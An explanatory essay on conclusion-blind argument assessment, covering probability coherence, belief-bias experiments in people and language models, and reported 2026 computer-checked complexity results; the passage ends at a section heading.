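# Must an argument be judged without regard to whether its conclusion is believable?

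## The rule of setting the conclusion aside, and the probability argument against it

Conclusion-blind assessment is the practice of judging an argument's premises and inferences while setting aside one's own opinion of its conclusion. Teachers of critical thinking recommend it as a guard against prejudice, since a reader who marks down every argument with an unwelcome conclusion will never learn anything unwelcome. Probability theory seems to count against the practice. If the conclusion of a valid argument is very unlikely, then at least one of its premises is probably false, so a reader who refuses to think about the conclusion ignores a reason to doubt the premises. The two views conflict whenever someone meets a proof, an experiment or a philosophical argument for something that looks absurd, and they also conflict in the debate over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

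Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a man who lives near Berkeley, California, where there are coyotes in the hills. A friend tells him that a coyote walked past her house, and he believes her. If she reported a polar bear instead, he would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. The polar bear case can be written as an argument with two premises: the friend says a polar bear walked past her house, and if she says so, one did. The conclusion is that a polar bear walked past her house.

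That argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. The coyote argument is valid in the same way. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The polar bear argument is almost certainly unsound, because its premise "if she says so, then one did" is almost certainly false. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The man's credence that a polar bear passed is his prior before his friend speaks and his posterior afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of her report as evidence. It is how many times more probable the report is if the bear was there than if it was not.

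The polar bear report may be better evidence than the coyote report. People fairly often mistake dogs for coyotes but hardly ever mistake anything for a polar bear, so false reports of polar bears should be rarer and the likelihood ratio higher. The man still disbelieves the polar bear report because his prior for a polar bear was so much lower.

### What the classroom rule asks for

D. C. Wilson gives students a form for judging arguments in *Part Three* of an open textbook on good reasoning from the University of Minnesota. Under "truth", the student judges each premise separately and defends each verdict. Under "logic", the student judges the step from premises to conclusion and defends that verdict, and under "soundness" combines the results. The form has no line for whether the conclusion is true. Wilson expects this to look like an oversight and answers that the student is grading "the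 quality of the reasoning for the conclusion", not the truth of the conclusion.

The main reason for the rule is that both good and bad arguments can have true or false conclusions. The University of Minnesota's *Part Five* gives an argument that dogs have four legs because George Washington was the first president, triangles have three sides, and three plus one is four. Every statement in it is true, but the premises don't support the conclusion. Another of its examples starts from the premises that every American president was a woman and that Martin Luther King was once president, and concludes that King was a woman. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is false. If Coretta Scott King replaces him, the argument is still valid and its premises are still false, but its conclusion is true. A second reason is that laboratory experiments have found belief bias, the tendency to judge an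 argument valid or strong because its conclusion is believable. A form without a line for the conclusion at least reduces the opportunity for that bias.

Other textbooks make the same distinction. Hurley, in *A Concise Introduction to Logic*, tells students to ask whether the premises support the conclusion and, separately, whether the premises are true. The University of the West Indies' *Testing for Validity* adds that the test for validity is whether the premises could be true while the conclusion was false, not whether the statements are actually true.

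Wilson teaches a milder rule than the slogan, though. He advises a student who has judged an argument sound but still doubts its conclusion to examine the argument again, because the student may have missed a flaw. The student may also end up accepting the conclusion. So an opinion of the conclusion can be a reason to look harder at the argument. But the form still has nowhere to record the doubt, which matters when the student finds no flaw the second time.

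### Four questions that the rule runs together

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which judgment the reader is making. There are at least four, and the polar bear gets a different treatment under each:

- Does the conclusion follow from the premises? It does.
- Are the premises true? The friend certainly made the report, but it is very doubtful that her saying so guarantees a bear.
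- How strong is the evidence? Fairly strong, if she is usually sober and truthful.
- What should the man finally believe? That no polar bear walked past.

The classroom rule works best for judging validity. A reader can see that the polar bear argument has a valid form without having an opinion about polar bears. The one exception is that an argument must be invalid if its premises are known to be true and its conclusion is known to be false. The University of Minnesota textbook compares such an argument to a building that collapses although its materials were good. This check helps only readers who are already sure of the premises.

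A reader can also judge the strength of evidence mostly without an opinion of the conclusion. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat everyday arguments as a claim plus evidence for it, and they note that researchers typically use the likelihood ratio to measure the quality of the evidence itself. This ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. A reader can estimate both probabilities without deciding whether the claim is true.

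It is harder to set the conclusion aside when judging whether the premises are true or deciding what to believe in the end. Wilson's form has a line for the premises but none for the final belief, so a student can fill it in perfectly and still not know what to think. The probability argument undermines the rule at the step where the student judges the premises.

### What an improbable conclusion does to the premises

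A sound argument has a true conclusion, so a reader's credence that an argument is sound cannot exceed their credence in its conclusion. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, proves the general point. If A entails C, then "A and not C" has probability zero, so C is at least as probable as A, and more probable if there is some chance that C is true and A is false. It would be absurd, for example, to think a thing more likely to be square than to have four sides.

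So a reader who gives a conclusion a probability of 0.05 and the soundness of its argument a probability of 0.5 has incoherent credences, meaning that they break the rules of probability. This mistake is easy to make on Wilson's form, where the reader judges each premise separately and each may look fine.

Readers usually do have an opinion of each premise separately, and the philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how doubt passes from the separate premises to the conclusion. Let the uncertainty *u* of a claim be one minus its probability. Then for any valid argument with premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C,

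$$u(C) \le u(A_1) + u(A_2) + \dots + u(A_n)$$

or in words, the conclusion's improbability is at most the sum of the premises' improbabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces the theorem itself to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

Edgington explains why it holds using a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. End to end the matches would measure 1.7, so to lie lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap stands for the probability that both are true. That probability is therefore at least 0.7, which is 1 minus the uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2. The conclusion is at least as probable as the overlap. With a third premise, one lays a third match against the overlap and repeats the step.

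Arguments can reach this worst case. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), Adams and Levine stated the partial converse: if an argument needs every one of its premises, some coherent set of credences makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Ten indispensable premises at 0.9 each therefore guarantee no minimum probability for the conclusion. The lottery paradox is the extreme case. In a lottery with a million tickets, "ticket 1 won't win" is nearly certain, and so is the same claim about every other ticket, yet together these claims entail that no ticket will win. Adams and Levine point out that someone who reasons from only two, three or four premises runs much less of this risk. So when a short argument has good premises and an absurd conclusion, small doubts about the premises can add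 up to only a little doubt about the conclusion.

The theorem also shows a weakness in Wilson's form. His guideline is that the verdict on soundness should be no better than the worst verdict on the premises or the logic. That is correct as an upper limit, but he goes on to call an argument about the air sacs of birds "probably sound" because its two premises are each "probably true", which does not follow. If "probably" means 0.6, the chance that both premises are true could be as low as 0.2, and it is 0.36 if they are independent.

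Suppose a reader gives each of the three premises of a valid argument a probability of 0.9. The uncertainties are 0.1 each and add up to 0.3, so the reader must give the conclusion at least 0.7. If the reader gave the conclusion 0.05 before reading the argument and still does afterward, the four probabilities are inconsistent, and the reader has to change at least one of them.

To be coherent, the reader can raise the conclusion to 0.7 or more, or keep it at 0.05 and raise the premises' total uncertainty to 0.95, say by lowering one premise to 0.25 and leaving the other two alone. Lowering all three to about 0.68 also works, but only on the strange assumption that two premises are hardly ever false together; if the premises are independent, all three have to fall to about 0.37. The reader can also put the conclusion at 0.4 and each premise at 0.8. Finally, the reader may doubt that the argument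 is valid, which amounts to adding a fourth premise, "if these three are true, so is the conclusion", with its own uncertainty. That uncertainty would have to be at least 0.65 to keep the conclusion at 0.05 without changing the other premises.

Coherence does not settle which of these to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* discusses Hartry Field's proposal to turn Adams's inequality into a rule about what credences people ought to have, and notes that a person can comply either by raising their credence in the conclusion or by readjusting their credences in the premises. Gilbert Harman had already made the corresponding point about plain belief. Someone who believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" need not go on to believe *q*, since *q* may be untenable, and then the sensible course is to give up one of the other two beliefs. One version of this is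 the Moorean shift, which is rejecting a premise of a valid argument because the conclusion is less believable than the premise's denial. Williamson's *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens* (2022) observes that logical form does not determine whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

The probability argument therefore shows that an opinion of the conclusion bears on the premises, but not that this opinion should prevail. The inequality is as good a reason to raise the conclusion's 0.05 as to lower the premises' 0.9s. Someone who uses the argument only against disagreeable conclusions overlooks that it can also be a reason to find them more probable.

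### How far new evidence should move a reader

Adams's inequality constrains credences at a single moment. For how they should change there is Bayes's rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes from MIT, give the rule as

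$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The first illustration is a screening test that detects 99% of the people who have a disease and gives a false alarm for 2% of those who do not. One person in 200 has the disease, so the prior odds are about 1 to 200. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is about 50, which makes the posterior odds about 1 to 4. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of disease, but a randomly chosen person who gets one is still probably healthy. These statements are consistent once we distinguish the strength of the evidence from the final belief.

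The same arithmetic works for arguments. Let K be the claim that all the premises of a valid argument are true, and let C be the conclusion. A reader starts by giving K a probability of 0.03 and C a probability of 0.05. C is a little more probable because it might be true for reasons unrelated to the premises. The reader then gets evidence for the premises, with a likelihood ratio of 20 for K. This evidence bears on C only through K, meaning that if K is false, the evidence is equally probable whether or not C is true.

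The prior odds of K are 3 to 97. Multiplying them by 20 gives 60 to 97, which is a probability of 60/157, or about 0.38. The new probability of C is this plus the probability of "C but not K", which falls from 0.02 to just over 0.01. The total is about 0.39.

Another reader starts with a probability of 0.3 for K and also gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of 20. The prior odds of 3 to 7 become posterior odds of 60 to 7, so K ends near 0.90, compared with 0.38 for the first reader. Both may have judged the evidence fairly, and arguing about its quality would not bring them closer, because they already agree about it.

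The two readers agree about how strongly the evidence supports K, but they may not agree about how strongly it supports C. For the first reader, the likelihood ratio for C is 12.4, because two fifths of that reader's credence in C rested on other grounds, which the evidence does not affect. For someone with credence 0.3 in K and 0.32 in C, it is 18.8. So people who agree about everything concerning the premises can honestly disagree about how good the evidence is for the conclusion. It is cleaner to assess the evidence by how strongly it supports the premises and then calculate the effect on C.

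### Using the prior once

Each of these calculations uses the prior once, as the prior odds. A reader double counts the prior by letting it lower their rating of the evidence and then applying it again to reach a posterior. Suppose the first reader reasons that K is far-fetched, so the evidence must be weaker than it looks, and rates it at 5 instead of 20. Multiplying by the prior odds of 3 to 97 then gives a posterior of 0.13, when the correct one is 0.38. The error grows with a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength. The correct probability of K is then about 0.93, but a reader who marks both pieces down to 5 reaches only 0.44.

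Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, built a model of what happens when the prior leaks into the rating in this way. Rewritten for the likelihood ratio *L* as defined here, a person whose prior is *b* perceives the ratio as

$$L' = L \cdot \frac{b^{\gamma} + (1-b)^{\gamma}}{2(1-b)^{\gamma}}$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes the shape of the distortion. Someone with a prior of 0.5 perceives the evidence correctly. With γ at one half, the reader who started K at 0.03 perceives the 20 as just under 12 and ends at 0.27. The order of the arguments begins to matter too, which it never should. Take a person at 0.5 who hears an argument with a ratio of 4 in favour and then an equally strong one against. In the model that person ends at 0.6, and with the arguments in the opposite order, at 0.43. Without the distortion the answer is 0.5 both times.

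Baccini and Hartmann also defend the people they model. A person who hears an argument may learn both the argument itself and how well the claim coheres, in light of the argument, with their other beliefs. Under certain conditions, updating properly on both gives the same result as the distorted formula. But as Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge, coherence with background beliefs normally goes into the prior as well. The defence works where the argument reveals some fit or misfit that the person had not already taken into account. Otherwise, the person is again counting the same background knowledge twice.

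An incredible claim can legitimately lower one's opinion of its source. After the polar bear report, the man near Berkeley should trust his friend's eyesight or honesty a little less. In the model that Hahn and colleagues use, the source's reliability and the claim's truth are separate unknowns, and the report depends on both, so it can change one's view of both. But the lower opinion of the friend is a result of the calculation, and it already reflects the improbability of polar bears. Using it to discount the same report counts that improbability twice.

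The prior is governed by the total evidence requirement, the principle that a final credence should rest on everything relevant that one knows. Whatever made the conclusion look unlikely beforehand is relevant, so a final belief must take it into account, although a single piece of evidence can be rated without regard to whether the conclusion is believable. Orloff and Bloom borrow an example from the physicist David MacKay in which two people have left blood at a crime scene, one of type O, which 60% of the local population has, and one of type AB, which 1% has. For a suspect named Alberto, who is type AB, the likelihood ratio for his presence at the scene is 50. For Oliver, a suspect who is type O, it is 0.83, which is weak evidence that he was not there.

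An analyst can work out both numbers without knowing anything else about either man, but neither number is the odds that the man was there. If Alberto has an alibi that leaves his prior odds at 1 to 10,000, the blood raises them to 1 to 200; if the other evidence had already made the odds even, the blood raises them to 50 to 1. The jury has to take the alibi into account, so if an analyst had already lowered the 50 because of it without saying so, the jury would count it twice.

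## The cigarette syllogism: judging validity in the laboratory

Conclusion-blind assessment has its best case in judging validity. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people can do this without letting the conclusion sway them. One of the arguments they used runs as follows:

- Premise 1: No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Premise 2: Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Conclusion: Some cigarettes are not addictive.

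This is a syllogism, an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. "Some" means "at least one". Most people think the conclusion is false, but it does follow from the premises. At least one cigarette is inexpensive, according to the second premise. If that cigarette were addictive, it would be an inexpensive addictive thing, and the first premise rules those out. So it is not addictive, and therefore some cigarettes are not addictive. The proof doesn't depend on facts about tobacco and would work for any other three categories.

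The conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes" does not follow from the same premises, though it may seem to. It is obviously true, since heroin is addictive. But in a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and shops also sell cheap cigarettes that are not addictive, both premises would be true and every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

### The 1983 experiments

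Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave four such arguments to each of 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic who had no experience with syllogisms. Each student judged two valid arguments, one with a believable conclusion and one with an unbelievable conclusion, and two invalid arguments that differed in the same way. Each argument had a different topic (police dogs, foreign aid, smoking or wealth), and the researchers rotated the topics across the four kinds of argument. They hid the premises in passages of about 80 words that read like newspaper articles. A separate group of 32 people had rated how believable the conclusions were.

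The instructions told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true. They were to answer "yes" if the conclusion necessarily followed and "no" otherwise, to take their time, and then to explain their answer. Two further experiments used 64 and 32 students. The percentages who answered "yes" were:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
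|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Second (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Third (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones, so they had some grasp of the logic. But they also accepted far more believable conclusions than unbelievable ones, and this effect was larger for invalid arguments. In the first experiment, an unbelievable conclusion lowered acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and by 84 points for invalid ones. The corresponding drops were 24 and 53 points in the second experiment and 38 and 61 in the third, where the difference between the drops fell just short of statistical significance.

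The two middle columns are the most striking, because in the first experiment those arguments had the same premises. Given "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive", or equivalent premises on another topic, 46% of students accepted the valid conclusion and 92% accepted the invalid one.

The later experiments tested some mundane explanations. In the second, one group saw the premises without the newspaper passage, another thought aloud while working, and another never had to explain anything. These changes made no detectable difference. In the third, Evans and colleagues told students to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, and repeated this at the end. Belief bias was still large, so the students probably hadn't just misunderstood the task.

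### Why belief matters more when the argument is invalid

Perhaps people accept a conclusion they already believe and check the logic only when they disbelieve it. This explanation, known as selective scrutiny, fits the first experiment well. Students distinguished valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, accepting 46% of the valid ones and 8% of the invalid ones, but not at all when it was believable.

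The recordings of students thinking aloud fit less well with the idea that disbelief makes people check the argument. If it did, students should have gone on to discuss the premises more often after reading an unbelievable conclusion. They did so only slightly more often, never mentioning a premise in 43% of the recordings for believable conclusions and 38% of those for unbelievable ones. Some students worked from the premises towards the conclusion, as a logician would. Even they sided with belief 54% of the time when an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, but only 30% of the time when a valid argument had an unbelievable one. They were looking at the premises in both cases, so a difference in whether they looked can't explain this gap.

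Evans and colleagues therefore preferred two other explanations, though they could not distinguish between them with their data. Some students may have thought a conclusion was acceptable as long as the premises didn't rule it out. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" is compatible with the premises, so these students would see no conflict between logic and belief and would say "yes". Alternatively, the materials may have been unbalanced. Raters put the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have influenced students more strongly towards "yes" than towards "no".

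In 2010 the psychologists Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit questioned whether the pattern revealed anything about reasoning. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, they argued that the usual analysis of these percentages was inappropriate and that a believable conclusion mainly makes people more willing to say "valid". The idea comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give a particular answer.

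A made-up example shows how this could produce the 1983 pattern. Suppose every argument gives the reader an impression of strength. For invalid arguments, these impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For valid arguments, they follow the same curve centred on 1. The reader says "valid" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. With a strict threshold of 1 for unbelievable conclusions, the reader accepts 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones. With a lenient threshold of −1 for believable conclusions, the reader accepts 98% and 84%. Belief has raised acceptance by 48 points for valid arguments and 68 points for invalid ones, although the reader is equally good at logic in both conditions.

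One way to test this is to remove the threshold. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms at once and had to pick the valid one, so a general readiness to say "valid" could not affect their accuracy. The first two experiments found no evidence of belief bias. Another way is to ask people how confident they are, which gives several thresholds instead of one. In 2018 psychologists pooled 22 such experiments with 993 participants and found that, on average, people distinguished valid from invalid arguments equally well whether the conclusions were believable or not.

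That average may hide differences between people. Of the participants, 182 had also answered three trick questions on which thinking twice helps. The 111 who got at least one right were better at logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, as selective scrutiny predicts. The other 71 were no better and, if anything, slightly worse. The 1983 results are also hard to explain by the threshold alone. Fitting the same bell curves to the percentages from the second experiment puts valid and invalid arguments about 1.4 standard deviations apart when the conclusion is unbelievable, but only 0.7 apart when it is believable. This calculation is rough because it treats 64 students as if they were one, but it suggests that a shift in willingness to say "valid" accounts for much of belief bias, though probably not all of it.

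The best way to follow the classroom rule depends on how belief affects judgment. If belief interferes with the reasoning itself, the remedy is to reason more carefully. If it mostly shifts the threshold, readers' sense of the logic is intact, but they demand less of agreeable conclusions. Comparing the argument with another one, as the forced-choice participants did, might then help more than studying it for longer.

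### Judging by probability instead of validity

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater have long argued that strict validity is the wrong standard for everyday reasoning, because people are rarely certain of their premises. On their view, people asked whether a conclusion follows tend to judge how probable it is, given the premises and whatever else they know. By that standard, people are right to accept "some addictive things are not cigarettes". Evans later took an interest in this approach. *Human Reasoning* (Over and Evans, 2024) describes a new school that treats ordinary reasoning as mostly drawing probable conclusions from degrees of belief. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* (Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues, 2015) explains that this approach extends the logician's notion of consistency to coherence, which makes it possible to study deduction from uncertain premises.

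Researchers can test whether people's credences are coherent, because Adams's inequality sets a minimum for the credence in a valid argument's conclusion. But if two premises get credences of 0.4 and 0.5, the minimum is zero and any answer is coherent. A person who answers at random will therefore often look rational, and a fair test has to allow for this.

*What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* (Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on syllogisms built from "if … then" statements. For most of the syllogisms, people's answers were coherent more often than chance would predict, whether or not the premises were believable. When their answers were incoherent, people were most often underconfident about arguments with unbelievable premises. Cruz and colleagues conclude that explaining belief bias does not require two separate processes, one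 for logic and one for belief.

This makes people look more reasonable than the table above does, but it doesn't show that the 1983 students reasoned correctly. Coherence better than chance is a modest achievement, and the experiment tested conditional statements rather than arguments about "some" and "no". More important, Evans and colleagues had told their students to assume the premises. If both premises have a probability of 1, the conclusion of a valid argument must have a probability of 1 too, however silly it is. A student who rejects it is also incoherent, unless they have stopped assuming the premises.

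### Were the students wrong?

Trippas, in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, gives the usual reason for calling these answers biased: an argument's validity is independent of its content. The experimenters had asked whether the conclusion would follow if the passage were true, so the task itself required students to set aside what they thought of the conclusion. By this standard, 54% of the answers to valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions were wrong in the first experiment, as were 92% of the answers to invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

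A more interesting defence is that people make mistakes in logic, and checking a conclusion against what they already know can help catch them. An argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid. A student who is sure of the premises and sure that all cigarettes are addictive could therefore infer that the argument is invalid without finding the faulty step, just as someone who calculates a negative length for a garden fence knows there's an error somewhere.

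How much the false conclusion should count against the argument's validity depends on how probable the premises are. Suppose a student gives the argument even odds of being valid, and let *q* be the student's probability that both premises are true. If the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. If it is invalid, assume for simplicity that the conclusion's truth is independent of the premises. Learning that the conclusion is false then multiplies the odds of validity by 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.9, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:10, which gives the student good reason to suspect the logic, but if *q* is 0.01, they hardly change.

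The cigarette syllogism belongs with the second figure. Its first premise, that no addictive things are inexpensive, is plainly false. Coffee is cheap and mildly addictive, and the cheap cigarettes in the second premise are more strongly addictive. The false premise already explains the false conclusion, so the conclusion's falsity gives the student no reason to think the argument invalid. As Evans and colleagues note, any valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. The shortcut therefore leads a reader to reject a valid argument only when the reader has misjudged the premises or the conclusion.

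The instruction to assume the premises doesn't justify the shortcut either. Someone who supposes that nothing addictive is cheap must also suppose that cheap cigarettes are not addictive. A student who takes the premises from the passage but the falsity of the conclusion from real life has confused the supposed situation with the actual one.

A reviewer of the 1983 paper suggested that the odd premises, rather than the conclusion, might have put students off. Evans and colleagues replied that most students had concentrated on the conclusion of these arguments, and that 70% of those who did reason from premises to conclusion accepted the inference. The same premises don't seem to have put off the 92% who accepted an invalid conclusion from them in the first experiment.

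In *Not All Syllogisms Are Created Equal*, Solcz (2011) varied the believability of the premises separately. For syllogisms of the cigarette type, the believability of the conclusion affected people's answers only when the premises were believable. When the premises were unbelievable, the effect disappeared, but it returned if Solcz told people to assume the premises were true or put "if" in front of them. People also remembered less of the content of syllogisms with unbelievable premises, which suggests that they had stopped paying attention to what the argument was about. Evans and colleagues told their students to assume the premises, so the two sets of results are compatible. But Solcz's results are a little awkward for the classroom rule, because they show that an instruction meant to keep people's minds on the logic can bring belief bias back.

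### Checking only what one doubts

In 1996 Evans and David Over defended selective scrutiny as a way to save effort. People have limited time and attention, and a bad argument does little harm to someone who already believes its conclusion for good reasons. Accepting an argument for a conclusion people disbelieve would mean revising other beliefs too, so it makes sense to check those arguments more carefully.

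This seems right as advice on where to look first. Wilson similarly advises students to re-examine an argument that appears sound if they still doubt its conclusion. Some evidence also suggests that belief-driven answers take little effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Is Logical Isn't Always True* describes an experiment in which Edward Stupple's team sorted people by their scores on a logic test. Those with low scores showed the most belief bias and answered more quickly. High scorers went beyond "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

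But the defence justifies only the decision not to check. A person who hasn't checked an argument should say that they don't know whether it is valid, and the students who said "yes" claimed to know. The policy also does harm that builds up over time, because each unchecked argument for a favourite belief looks like one more reason to hold it. Someone who hears ten bad arguments and examines none may end up far more confident than the evidence warrants. The harm would be small if people gave unchecked arguments no weight, but they do seem to give them weight when they rate political arguments.

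### Belief bias in language models

Language models make the same mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten open models on syllogisms with true or false conclusions. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer at once, it was right about every valid argument with a true conclusion but only about 61% of valid arguments with a false one. The researchers then averaged the model's internal activity over the arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The result was a direction in the model's internal space that represents validity, and they found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The two had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. Adding the plausibility direction to the model's activity could flip its verdict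 on validity, and adding the validity direction could flip its verdict on plausibility. The researchers also measured bias on a scale where 1 means that plausibility alone decides the verdict on validity. A correction computed from the difference between the two tasks cut the bias from 0.35 to 0.07 without reducing accuracy. Letting the model reason step by step cut it to 0.10, even though the two directions remained about as similar as before.

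Not all models show the bias, and it is as easy to mismeasure in models as in people. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, found that 12 of 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed. The average gap across all 14 was about 11 points, though it was under 2 points for the four most accurate models. The average is hard to interpret because, by their counts, 64 of the 82 problems on which logic and belief agreed were invalid, compared with 20 of the other 78. A model that called everything invalid would therefore show a "bias" of about 52 points without considering belief. The model with the largest gap, 47 points, did reject most valid arguments. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, found a similar problem in a competition to build unbiased systems, where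 only four entries on the basic task showed more bias than chance errors would produce. Their own entry used a small language model only to translate each sentence into logical notation. A theorem prover, a program that checks whether the conclusion follows from the form alone, then judged the argument. On their validation problems, this raised accuracy from 84% to 96% compared with asking the same model directly, and reduced the measured effect of content from 14.7 points to 2.3. The remaining clear errors came from the translation, the only step where the meaning of the words can still affect the result.

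## Computer-checked proofs that overturned expert expectations

A program that checks arguments by their form alone can also check proofs that no human has yet understood. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption about hard computing problems that researchers had worked with since 1999. The company published one version for human readers and another for the proof checker Lean. Two days later the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow declared the hypothesis "toast" in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He added that he had not verified the proof himself.

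### What the hypothesis said about 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", which must all be true at once. An exhaustive search tries every possible setting of the variables, and with 30 variables there are 2³⁰, a little over a billion.

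In an interview with Peterman, in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, Ryan Williams of MIT describes a simple way to avoid trying all 2ⁿ settings of a formula's *n* variables. The search starts with any clause. The clause's three variables have eight possible settings, one of which makes it false, so the search tries only the other seven. It then does the same with whatever is left of the formula. For 30 variables this means at most 7¹⁰ attempts, or about 282 million. In general the work grows like 1.91ⁿ, and better algorithms lower the base further.

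Under ETH, this progress must stop at some base above 1. More exactly, there is some number *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas. Under SETH, a stronger version that covers longer clauses, the base approaches 2 as the clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, with *m* clauses, in time

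$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

where *O* hides constant factors. What matters is the exponent of 2 divided by *n*. Apart from the constant, that is log log *n* over the square root of log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. It shrinks very slowly: with logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But it does eventually drop below any *c* that a defender of ETH might name, so no such *c* exists.

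Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm beats exhaustive search only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so programmers' long experience with real formulas could never have revealed that ETH was false, and the refutation won't help them now. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical solvers already use.

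Researchers cared about ETH mainly because of theorems of the form "if ETH is true, then this other problem is hard too". Those theorems are still correct, but each now gives a valid argument with a false premise. As Fortnow points out, the conclusions may still be true.

### What the experts had expected

Complexity theorists can't prove most of what they believe about hard problems. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argues that they should hold beliefs anyway, since staying agnostic means throwing away evidence. Williams went further and published a list of estimated likelihoods in a Springer anniversary volume in October 2019. According to *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019), the list gave only 80% to P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Williams told Peterman that he had started at about 75%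 and went up to 80% after his college classmate Scott Aaronson protested. In a passage copied onto Stack Exchange, Williams warned that the figures were "nothing too rigorous" and that their order mattered more.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) implies P ≠ NP, because a problem that needs exponential time can't be solved in polynomial time. So anyone who assigns P ≠ NP a probability of 80% can't coherently assign ETH a higher one. In his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from about 2014, Williams said he believed the strong version (SETH) was false, called this a minority opinion, and joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime.

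His reason was that algorithms keep turning out faster than anyone expected, while proofs that a problem is hard mostly confirm what people already thought. Fortnow disagreed, and in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) he called Williams's 20% estimate for P = NP "nearly 20% too high". He wrote that people who argue from past surprises pick out a few results and ignore the vast majority that went as expected, like someone who expects to win the lottery because others have won it. He was less sure of SETH. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) grants that nobody could be completely confident of it, but says a disproof was unlikely in the near future. That forecast was reasonable, since the disproof took another ten years.

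According to Williams, Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose SETH, insists that he and his colleagues deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture. They wanted something at the edge of what anyone understood. Believers and skeptics used the same theorems, which show that a faster algorithm for certain textbook problems would refute SETH. Believers concluded that the textbook algorithms were already the best possible, while Williams looked for faster ones. He never found one that refuted SETH, but his failed attempts led him to other theorems.

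A result on matrix multiplication overturned another expectation. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ operations. Decades of work lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to end at 2. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a method with an exponent as close to 2.25 as one likes. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists this method among the results formalized in Lean. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that on 24 November OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. This was the kind of surprise Williams thought rare, a proof that a problem is harder than people had believed.

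### How a proof checker works

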